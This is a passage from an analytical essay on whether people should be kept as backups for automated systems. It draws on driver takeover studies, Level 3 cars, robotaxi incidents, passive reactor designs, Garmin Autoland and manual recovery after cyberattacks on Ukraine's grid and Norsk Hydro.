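The car must also check beforehand that someone could respond to a transition demand. It must issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It also looks for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it hasn't detected at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it must sound a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. Someone who nods off could therefore sleep for up to 45 seconds before the demand comes, which is tolerable only because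 the car is still driving.

These rules leave the driver with a smaller safety role than the word "fallback" suggests. The car must manage every situation, including its own failures, until the driver takes over or the car has stopped. But if it can't reach a safer place, it may have to stop in its own lane, and a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard. An attentive driver can prevent such a stop by taking over and driving on through the rain.

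### Touching the wheel and driving well

Drivers usually respond well within ten seconds. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average response time of 2.72 seconds. They measured from the car's demand that the driver take over, or from the hazard if the car gave no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

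The average time drivers took to take back control ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds across groups and conditions. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its members had no reason to hurry. Comparisons within the same study showed that several factors clearly affected how long drivers took.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
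| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Audible alert instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 seconds |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and audible alerts are each based on five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better supported, and it is large enough to determine whether the driver in the lorry example stops in time.

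But these times are a poor measure of how well people drove afterwards. A driver can grab the wheel within three seconds and still not know whether there is a car in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found fast but dangerous responses, with violent braking or steering, when people had little time or a lot to think about. With more time, drivers check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first, so a slower takeover can be better.

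Two earlier reviews give a rough idea of how much time a good takeover needs. Radlmayr and Bengler concluded that less than 7 seconds is not enough for a fully distracted driver, while Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds seemed adequate, depending on the driver and the situation. A distracted person may therefore need two or three times as long to take over well as to touch the controls. The UN's 10 seconds fits these estimates, though with little margin.

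Gold, Happee and Bengler looked more directly at safety in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018). They built statistical models from 753 simulator takeovers and checked them against 729 others, most from unrelated research teams. The models accurately predicted takeover times and the probability of a crash. The time available, traffic density and previous experience of takeovers mattered most, while drivers' ages and what they had been doing beforehand explained little. The small effect of what drivers had been doing seems to conflict with the large effect of holding a phone. However, all the experiments used to build the models had the same hazard, two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so the results may apply less to other situations.

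A more recent meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, also examined acceleration, lane position and crash rates after the takeover. It linked alerts to about 65 per cent shorter takeover times, and displays projected in the driver's line of sight to about 15 per cent shorter times. Zhang's team had estimated that an alert saves only about 0.6 seconds, or roughly a fifth of the average takeover time. The two analyses also have conflicting results on traffic, which the newer one associated with faster takeovers. Both support giving drivers a clear alert, but neither provides a reliable figure for how much it helps.

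Average takeover times also don't show the slow responses, which matter most for safety. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 1 driver in 50 would then take more than 7 seconds, and 1 in 370 more than 10. If cars waited 10 seconds for the driver, they would have to stop themselves about 2,700 times in a million takeover demands.

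The slowest drivers may take longer to respond than these studies suggest, because the published averages leave out people who never responded and most of the studies tested each person more than once. But only 5 of the 129 studies took place in a real car, and simulators might exaggerate delays because people in no real danger may feel less urgency. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to say how much time would be safe.

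Drivers also need practice, and a good system gives them little of it. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that hands over once every 15,000 miles, so its owner might drive only about 50 times in a lifetime. The Level 3 cars sold so far drive themselves only on some roads at limited speeds. Their owners still drive by hand most of the time, but they lack practice at being interrupted.

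On this evidence, the second premise holds reasonably well when an awake driver gets a clear alert and the car keeps driving for ten seconds. It is much weaker when the driver has to notice the error without an alert.

### Google's commuters

In 2013, Google lent self-driving cars to employees for their commutes and learned how quickly people stop watching. The cars drove themselves most of the time but occasionally needed human oversight. Two former Google engineers told the journalist John Markoff, whose account DSHR's Blog quotes, that cameras inside the cars recorded employees climbing into the back seat, climbing out of an open window and kissing while the car was moving. Others fell asleep. John Krafcik, who later ran Google's self-driving business, Waymo, called the findings "pretty scary" and said it was hard for people to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness".

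Google gave up on driver takeover and switched to designing a slow vehicle with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Waymo's later robotaxis don't rely on passengers to take over either. In the years after Google's switch, Ford and Volvo also said they would skip Level 3, because they doubted that a driver who had stopped paying attention could take over safely at short notice.

The commuter trial is persuasive but crude evidence. Neither Markoff's account nor Krafcik's gives figures for how many people misbehaved or how many takeovers failed. The employees were supposed to be supervising the car, so the trial is better evidence about Level 2 than about Level 3. A car that met the UN regulation would have prompted the driver to take back control about a second after they left the seat.

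Newer evidence on supervision supports this. Raffi Krikorian once ran Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained drivers to intervene when a car made a mistake. He had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, for three years when his car began to behave oddly in a turn. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. He says his memory of the crash is hazy and he doesn't know what the system was doing, so his intervention may have come too late or made things worse. He also cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, in which drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and leaves the driver to steer.

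### Why carmakers dropped Level 3

For the cars they sell to the public, BMW and Mercedes moved to systems that need more from the driver. Doubts about takeover don't seem to have driven that decision, since they would presumably have led the companies to systems that need less.

BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced a system that worked at up to 60 km/h, by day or night, and was available only in Germany. According to BMWBLOG, it cost €6,000, while BMW's newer Level 2 system costs €1,450 on another model. The Level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road. The revised 7 Series of 2026 has only a Level 2 system, according to a company spokesperson quoted in the trade paper Automobilwoche and cited in heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

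One BMW executive has since explained the decision by saying that the company had to be profitable and would pursue higher levels of automation once it had a feasible business model, BMWBLOG reports. Joachim Post, the head of development, said that too few customers had chosen the system for it to be profitable. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW again cited weak demand in November 2026 while continuing to develop the technology.

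Mercedes had sold its Drive Pilot system in Germany, where it eventually worked at up to 95 km/h, and in the United States, where it worked only on certain roads in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Buyers paid for the equipment and then $2,500 a year, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. EVMagz says the car generally had to follow another vehicle, and drivers had 10 seconds to respond to a demand to take over.

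These limits made the service poor value. A commuter who spent half an hour a day in suitable traffic, 200 days a year, would pay $25 for each hour of free time. If only ten minutes a day qualified, the price would be $75 an hour, before counting the equipment.

Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the value to customers and US regulation, which required it to certify a Level 3 car state by state. According to EVMagz, the German business newspaper Handelsblatt cited high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. The revised S-Class instead offers a Level 2 system that covers more kinds of road. Mercedes is also preparing the S-Class for use as a Level 4 robotaxi. Autoblog's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026) points out that this would avoid the problems of handing over to a driver.

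Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its system was ready, then shelved it because of cost, technical challenges and uncertain demand. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that Stellantis still describes the system as available but admits that it never reached the market.

None of the three companies' reported reasons is that drivers failed to take over. That is weak evidence that drivers did well, because a carmaker has little to gain by saying publicly that its customers respond badly. But the commercial reasons are plausible on their own. BMW charged about four times as much for a feature that worked only in slow motorway traffic as for one that drivers can use far more often.

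Doubts about drivers may still have indirectly added to the cost. Because the driver may be looking away, a Level 3 car has to be able to drive itself for at least ten seconds and then stop. Carscoops attributes the high cost of BMW's system to laser sensors, powerful computers and extra validation. The manufacturer also takes on more of the legal risk when the car is responsible for the driving. At Level 2, the driver has to catch the car's mistakes, which saves the manufacturer money but relies on the kind of supervision that failed in Google's trial.

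Drivers respond somewhat faster when they are supposed to be watching. In the studies Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers took an average of 2.14 seconds to respond at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above, although the experiments also differed in other ways. That advantage of about two-thirds of a second helps only if the driver is actually watching and recognises the automation's mistake.

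Better evidence about takeover may already exist inside the cars. The UN regulation requires them to record interactions between the system and the driver. If BMW and Mercedes published how many drivers responded within ten seconds, and what happened in the next minute, researchers could compare the simulator results with how ordinary owners behave on real roads.

### Who is still pursuing it

Regulators still see drivers as a fallback. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, with support from China, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and the United States. A system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

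*The UN GTR for ADS*, from the security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the new rules cover both systems that need a person to take over and systems that don't. A system that relies on a person must check that they are ready before it hands over control, and bring the car to a safe state if they don't respond. While regulators were working out the details in April, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that both kinds of system must aim to stop in a safe place. On that reading, manufacturers would have to build an engineered fallback even for cars with a driver on board.

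Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is going further and writing mandatory national standards for Levels 3 and 4. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer eyes-off driving from 2028, starting with an electric Cadillac. Mercedes may also return, since Mobility Engineering Technology's *Mercedes Unveils S-Class Amidst Celebrating 140 Years* says that the new S-Class comes with "promises of Level 3 support".

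The Chinese standards will also strengthen user training requirements, mainly to prevent misuse. Training could improve takeovers too, since drivers in the 2019 meta-analysis responded about a second faster the second time. A dealer could give each buyer a practice takeover demand on a test track at little cost. But the experiments repeated the takeover in the same session or a later one, and an owner might wait months for a real demand. Researchers would need to test whether the benefit lasts that long.

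## Systems that fall back to a safe state without a person

A robotaxi has no driver, so it has to stop itself when something goes wrong. Some reactors and small aircraft can also handle certain emergencies without human help. These systems are a test of the fourth premise, that no engineered fallback performs as well as a practised person at lower cost.

A system is in a *safe state* when it can stay as it is without immediate danger, like a reactor that has been shut down and cooled. The closest equivalent for a driverless car is the minimal-risk condition, in which the car is stopped, preferably at the side of the road, where it is less of a hazard.

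Some systems reach a safe state by stopping when something fails, as a lift does when its brakes clamp after a power cut. Others must keep working after a failure, as an airliner does when it loses an engine. *Graceful degradation* means losing functions in steps while keeping the essential ones. For example, a car with a faulty side camera might stop changing lanes and drive slowly to the next car park.

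The choice depends largely on how long the backup has to work. The table uses an invented failure rate for the backup, averaging one failure per 10,000 hours of use.

| Situation | Time the backup has to work | Chance that it fails in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Car coming to a stop | 15 seconds | 1 in 2.4 million |
| Small aircraft 19 minutes from landing | 19 minutes | 1 in 32,000 |
| Airliner three hours from an airport | 3 hours | 1 in 3,300 |
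| Reactor that must cool itself for three days | 72 hours | 1 in 140 |

One backup of this quality might be enough for a car, but an airliner needs several, and a reactor designer has good reason to prefer a cooling system with very few parts that can fail.

### A car that pulls over

Suppose a laser sensor fails on a robotaxi in city traffic. The car has to go through five steps.

1. It detects the fault, perhaps because the sensor's readings no longer match the cameras.
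2. It judges what still works. The brakes and steering are fine, but it can't see well to the right.
3. It chooses a manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane, pulling over to the kerb or driving slowly to somewhere better.
4. It carries out the manoeuvre and keeps checking that the way is clear.
5. It recovers. Someone may have to restart the car or fetch it, and help the passengers.

A car that makes a mistake in the second step can then carry out the wrong manoeuvre perfectly. A driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did this in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's regulators. A car with a human driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing, threw her into the Cruise car's path and drove off. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath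 and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Fortune (2024) reports that the car detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got its own position wrong. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, these mistakes led the car to drive on when it should have made an emergency stop.

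A rule that a car must stay put after any collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave cars blocking the road after every scraped bumper. Suppose a blocked lane does $1,000 of harm on average and dragging someone does $10 million. Pulling over is then better only if the car is more than 99.99 per cent sure that nobody is underneath. A human driver could get out and look, although the one who first hit the woman did not stop.

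Cruise had people watching remotely, but they seem to have had little chance to intervene. According to an internal interviewer's notes, one remote operator saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator, so the evidence is weak. To intervene, an operator would have had to understand the scene and stop the car within moments, and the second premise casts doubt on that kind of takeover.

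Cruise also took hours to understand what its car had done. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, but the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3.45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later suspended Cruise's permit, saying that the company had not disclosed the pull-over movement and that the department had learned of it from another agency. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. Still, regulators can't judge how well a fallback works if the company running it doesn't explain its failures.

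### When a whole fleet stops

Unlike the Cruise car, which moved when it should have stayed put, many of Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco stayed still for too long on 20 December 2025. A power cut affected nearly a third of the city and put out traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car that is unsure may ask a remote adviser to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a backlog of confirmation requests built up.

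A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 800 cars share 10 remote advisers. If each question takes 30 seconds, the advisers can answer 20 a minute. When each car drives for an hour between questions, about 13 questions arrive each minute and the wait is short. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask after every 20 minutes of driving. Keeping all the cars moving would require about 40 answers a minute. Because the advisers can give only 20, the queue grows until about 400 cars are standing still, each waiting about 20 minutes for an answer. Doubling the number of advisers or halving how often cars need to ask would remove most of the queue.

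Waymo's (2026) filing to state regulators gives a timeline of the real event. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual number, and at about 5.55 pm Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of these stops. The count of 1,593 includes some ordinary waits in traffic, so it overstates how often the cars were stuck because of dark signals.

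According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, in its account of a March 2026 public hearing, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and at least three cars hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that number is almost certainly Waymo's count of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

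Each car was probably safe for its passengers while it waited. But the power cut was a common-cause failure, so hundreds of cars needed help from the same small group of advisers at once. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so advisers might have had to move them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

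Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. These changes address the cause of the backlog, but they also remove some of the checks Waymo had introduced as a precaution. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should demand some proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also cut the mobile connection to the advisers, which more staff would not fix.

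### Waymo's crash record

These events need to be weighed against a very good record in ordinary driving. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five US urban areas without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it compares their crash rates with those of local human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
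| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that US rules require. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human injury rate in the San Francisco comparison is more than three times that in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police, but doesn't adjust the figures for the other two types of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, presents an earlier version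 of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles.

The 95 per cent reduction implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance could have moved the result somewhat, but the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. The reduction would be smaller against a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The distance driven is also too short to show much about deaths alone, because at the US death rate the RAND researchers used, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes.

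Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much safer a trained driver ready to take over could make the cars, though they don't measure that effect directly. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the cars spent about 11 million hours on the road. Paying someone $20 an hour to sit in each car would have cost about $217 million, or $72 million for each serious crash, even if these drivers had prevented all three and caused none. Preventing some of the 180 or so lesser injury crashes would add to the benefit, but this is still strong evidence against the fourth premise for ordinary city driving.

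The crash figures leave out other kinds of harm, such as a car delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes. The reduction in crashes is smallest for rear-end collisions, which accounted for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, nearly half of the total, against 169 expected for human drivers. Cautious braking might contribute to some of them, but the published totals don't show which vehicle was in front.

### Reactors that cool themselves

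An hour after a reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces heat equal to about 1 per cent of the reactor's full power, or roughly 35 megawatts in a large reactor. After three days, this falls to about a third of 1 per cent, or roughly 11 megawatts. At Three Mile Island, pumps had to carry this heat away.

Passive designs rely on gravity, evaporation and the natural movement of warm water instead of pumps. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor, which runs in China and the US state of Georgia, to keep itself cool for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or outside electricity. Valves open, and water from tanks inside the building absorbs heat from the core and boils. The steam condenses on the building's steel inner shell, and the water runs back down. Meanwhile, water from a tank on the roof trickles over the outside of the shell and evaporates.

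After three days, someone has to refill the roof tank. By then, about 5 litres of water a second is enough, which a fire pump can easily supply. Staff have three days to connect the pump, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island had to interpret conflicting instruments within minutes. Practice still helps, because it can reveal a flat battery or the wrong hose fitting, but many more people could learn to connect a pump than to interpret those instruments.

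US rules now recognise a class of reactor that depends even less on people. The NRC published the final version of Part 53, its new licensing rules for reactors, in March 2026. eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria for such a plant:

- It meets the NRC's safety limits without relying on human action to deal with an accident.
- A risk assessment shows the same for all the events analysed.
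- No function needed for safety depends on a person.
- Credible human errors can't disable the safety features, and nobody has to operate them by hand if equipment fails.
- No important human action is needed even as an extra layer of defence.

The rule doesn't specify a number of hours. Its fourth criterion addresses the accident at Three Mile Island, where the automatic cooling worked until people intervened. A plant whose operators could turn off essential cooling by mistake would fail this criterion, even if the cooling worked well by itself.

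These plants still need operators, but their general licence comes with the job instead of being issued to each person by the NRC. Under eCFR's *§ 53.820 Cessation of individual applicability*, the general licence lapses when the person leaves that job. CustomsMobile's *§ 53.805 Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* lists the abilities operators must have, including understanding the plant's data, evaluating emergency conditions, starting a shutdown and directing other staff.

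eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires operators to follow their own plant's proficiency programme rather than work a fixed number of shifts. The programme must include steps for restoring proficiency when it lapses. Operators must handle the controls of the plant or a simulator during training and take repeat examinations at intervals that the plant proposes and the NRC approves. Anyone who fails must stop operating the reactor until they have retrained and passed.

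It is still worth examining operators on emergencies that the plant can handle without them, because they also run the plant day to day and the criteria cover only events that someone has analysed. The owner of the Longford plant had not studied the danger that arose there. An operator who understands the reactor is a modest defence against such gaps, and the fourth criterion limits the harm the operator can do by mistake.

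### An aircraft that lands itself

An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait for help, because its wings produce lift only while it moves through the air. It reaches a safe state only after landing, so any fallback has to keep flying it until then, which can take hours over an ocean.

Garmin's Autoland can land small aircraft without a pilot's help. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it starts by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, flies there, transmits the plan by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot can switch it off at any time.

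On the day of the San Francisco power cut, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Garmin's Autoland switched itself on, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The system flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed. Garmin confirmed that this was Autoland's first start-to-finish use in a real emergency, King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports.

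Autoland announced on the radio that a pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were fit to fly. Their employer said they chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. They monitored it and were ready to take over. The employer also said the system is all-or-nothing, so the crew could not use only some of its functions and do the rest themselves. A system they could partly switch off might have let them talk to air traffic control normally while the automation flew.

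By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and this was still its only recorded emergency use (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only one time in 20 could have the same record. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to come from test flights and certification.

But Autoland doesn't have to be nearly as good as a practised pilot to be worth having. Many King Airs fly with only one pilot, and if that pilot collapses, the only person left to land the plane may be a passenger who has never flown one. Putting a second pilot on every flight would cost far more than Autoland. The fourth premise is harder to dismiss when there are two healthy pilots on board. Autoland steers with the same control surfaces as the pilots, so it could not improvise as the United Airlines crew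 did in 1989 after losing the use of theirs.

### The work that returns to people

All of these fallbacks still need people. Even the King Air needed an air traffic controller, who told other aircraft to wait and closed the airport until someone could clear the runway. The remaining jobs call for different skills than a takeover does, and most allow more time.

When a remote adviser tells a car that it may cross a junction, the car still does the driving, so the adviser isn't taking over. The adviser has to understand a street scene from camera images and answer quickly. Advisers practise this regularly on ordinary requests, so their skill should fade less than that of someone who waits months for a failure. In the San Francisco power cut, the problem was too few answers, and nothing in Waymo's filing suggests that the advisers gave bad ones. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose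 how many remote operators it has for each car.

Roadside crews need to know how to disengage a car's automation and drive it away by hand. For now, most of them can drive because they do it in their daily lives. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars. San Francisco officials told the hearing that clearing the cars was not the city's job, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged that position. If firefighters do the work anyway, the company bears only part of the cost of the fallback, and a fair test of the fourth premise has to include the rest.

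The people who manage a crisis have the least practice. At Waymo, someone had to recognise that requests were overwhelming the advisers and decide to take hundreds of cars off the road, which took almost an hour. City officials also complained that in one case the company took nearly an hour to respond. Waymo now says it has a round-the-clock team of incident managers with public safety experience. It could test them with unannounced simulations of a power cut, timing how long they take to suspend the service and answer the fire department's calls.

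## Running without automation after an outage or attack

A person can be worth keeping as a machine's backup even if they perform worse than it does, because they only have to succeed on some of the occasions when it fails. Suppose a control system fails once in 1,000 uses. An identical second copy would be just as reliable on average, but the two would fail together if both ran the same faulty code on the same data. A person who succeeds 80 per cent of the time would prevent four out of five of these failures, provided that whatever caused the machine to fail doesn't also impair the person.

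Backups that aren't identical can also suffer common-cause failures. Programs written by separate teams can share a fault if both teams misread the same specification, use the same software library or rely on the same sensor. Two AI models trained on similar data may make some of the same mistakes, so a second model isn't automatically an independent check. An attacker can also make both systems fail deliberately, for instance by stealing a password that opens both.

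### When the fallback fails too

In the earlier airline example, an independent engineered fallback reduced the failures pilots had to handle from 10 a year to 0.1. With so few failures left for pilots, practice was worth only $15 million but cost $400 million.

If 10 per cent of the failures also disable the fallback, one failure a year goes straight to the pilots. The fallback misses 1 per cent of the other nine, which adds 0.09, so pilots face 1.09 failures a year. Practice saves $150 million for each failure that reaches them, so it is worth about $164 million a year, 11 times as much as before but still well below the cost. Practice breaks even only if about 26 per cent of failures disable both systems.

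Engineers would gain little by improving the fallback's ordinary performance. Halving its misses would leave pilots with 1.05 failures a year to handle, compared with 0.6 if engineers instead halved the share of failures that disable both systems.

The result changes if one event can hit the whole fleet, as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars. With 1 million flights a year, each lasting an hour and three-quarters, about 200 aircraft are in the air at any moment. Suppose that once every 20 years a faulty software update disables the automation and the fallback on all of them. Unpractised pilots would lose 40 aircraft and practised pilots 10, so practice would save $30 billion each time.

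| Case | Average failures a year that reach pilots | Yearly value of practice | Value minus $400 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fallback | 0.1 | $15 million | −$385 million |
| 10 per cent of failures disable both | 1.09 | $164 million | −$236 million |
| 26 per cent of failures disable both | about 2.7 | $400 million | 0 |
| 10 per cent disable both, plus a fleet-wide loss every 20 years | 11.09 | $1.66 billion | +$1.26 billion |

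If 10 per cent of ordinary failures disabled both systems, practice would be worthwhile as long as a fleet-wide loss happened more than about once every 127 years. No airline has records long enough to rule that out, so the decision depends on judgement. The example assumes that pilots do as well in 200 simultaneous emergencies as in one, although that many might overwhelm air traffic controllers and runways. If practice saved only 10 aircraft instead of 30, a fleet-wide loss would have to happen more than about once every 42 years for practice to be worthwhile.

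Airlines could also limit the damage by installing updates on a few aircraft first, or by using unrelated software in different parts of the fleet. With two unrelated programs, failures might happen twice as often, but each would affect only half the aircraft.

### Restoring Ukraine's grid by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had entered the companies' networks at least six months earlier through infected email attachments and stolen staff passwords. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reports that the attackers used the companies' own control software to disconnect at least 27 substations.

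The three companies used different control systems, yet the attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. The attackers didn't need a bug in any of the systems because they could log in as staff. They also sabotaged the recovery by wiping computers and overwriting the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so nobody could switch the power back on remotely. In at least one company, they scheduled a cut in the control system's backup power.

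The companies switched to manual operation, which essentially meant disconnecting infected computers from the grid (Insurance Journal, 2016). *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that they restored power in less than six hours in most places. But the worst-hit companies then spent months in manual mode because they couldn't trust their networks.

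This is good evidence that people can restore a service after an attack has defeated both the automation and its backups. It is weaker evidence for special training, because power cuts were common in the region and crews had presumably had plenty of recent practice, which staff at a more reliable utility might lack. Better security might also have prevented the blackout. Sobczak and Behr report that at least three other Ukrainian energy companies targeted in the same campaign stopped the attackers before they did physical damage.

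### Norsk Hydro's paper orders

On 19 March 2019, attackers hit thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company refused to pay, and had to work without much of its computer network for weeks. Briggs (2019) reports in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* that employees worked with pen and paper for the first days, and that retired colleagues who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back. Microsoft published this account and had helped with the recovery.

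Hydro said that four of its five business areas produced close to normal amounts, though with a lot of extra labour. The fifth, which makes aluminium parts to order, did much worse. Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant* reports that its building-systems operations were at 40 to 50 per cent of normal output nine days after the attack, and later at about 60 per cent. By then its main European and North American factories had reached 85 per cent. Hydro estimated the total cost of the attack at around 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million.

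During the ransomware attack on Hydro, some workers operated machines by hand, but many sites mainly lacked information about what to make. The manual skills the company needed were therefore partly clerical. *Ransomware taught key lessons*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, notes that Hydro had kept its office computers separate from its factories, which helped it continue production.

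That work depended on records that staff had already printed. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* reports that a sales manager in Belgium had printed a plant's entire order book just hours before anyone identified the attack, and that staff built a manual system around it. A team in Hamburg was better prepared, having printed a list of 16,000 spare parts months earlier. According to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, staff at another plant took old computers out of storage and bought nearly all the printers, paper and cartridges at a local shop, while salespeople carried orders to the factory floor.

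The retired employees had skills the company could call on without having paid to maintain them. Those skills will be lost as the retirees age, and a workforce that has never used paper orders may find it much harder to switch to them.

Hydro's computer staff in Denmark also bought a new server and 25 PCs, wrote a replacement system for the factory floor and taught people to use it at four plants. If the machines are intact and only the software is lost, rebuilding it quickly may be better than preparing to work without it.

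### Navigation without electronics

The US Navy's training in celestial navigation shows how little time a backup skill can take to teach. The Navy had stopped teaching it to make room for its electronic charting system. Rear Admiral Michael White, who headed the Navy's training, told Michigan Public (2016) that "we don't have infinite training time available". When the Naval Academy resumed classroom teaching in 2015, it gave future officers three hours of celestial navigation, according to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015). Nearly 600 students a summer also saw it in use on training cruises.

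Three hours of instruction can teach the principle but can't make someone proficient. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* quotes one person who thought that learning to use a sextant in practice could take a year of classes. The seven-week course for ship navigators is a more serious attempt to maintain the skill. Still, a brief introduction may be of some use, because an officer who knows the method exists can relearn it faster or at least know whom to ask.

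Even a trained navigator may depend on equipment that fails in an outage. Navy crews normally use a computer program called STELLA to turn star sights into a position. Arneson lists electrical failure among the more likely causes of losing electronic navigation, and it could disable STELLA along with the GPS receiver. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* describes a plan to do every calculation by hand and plot positions on paper during one voyage of the USS Essex, which would test the loss of both STELLA and GPS.

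### What governments advise

In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and three other federal bodies issued *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, which advises operators of power stations, waterworks and factories to maintain their ability to run systems manually and to practise doing so. It calls for routine tests but doesn't specify how many hours people should practise or how well they should perform.

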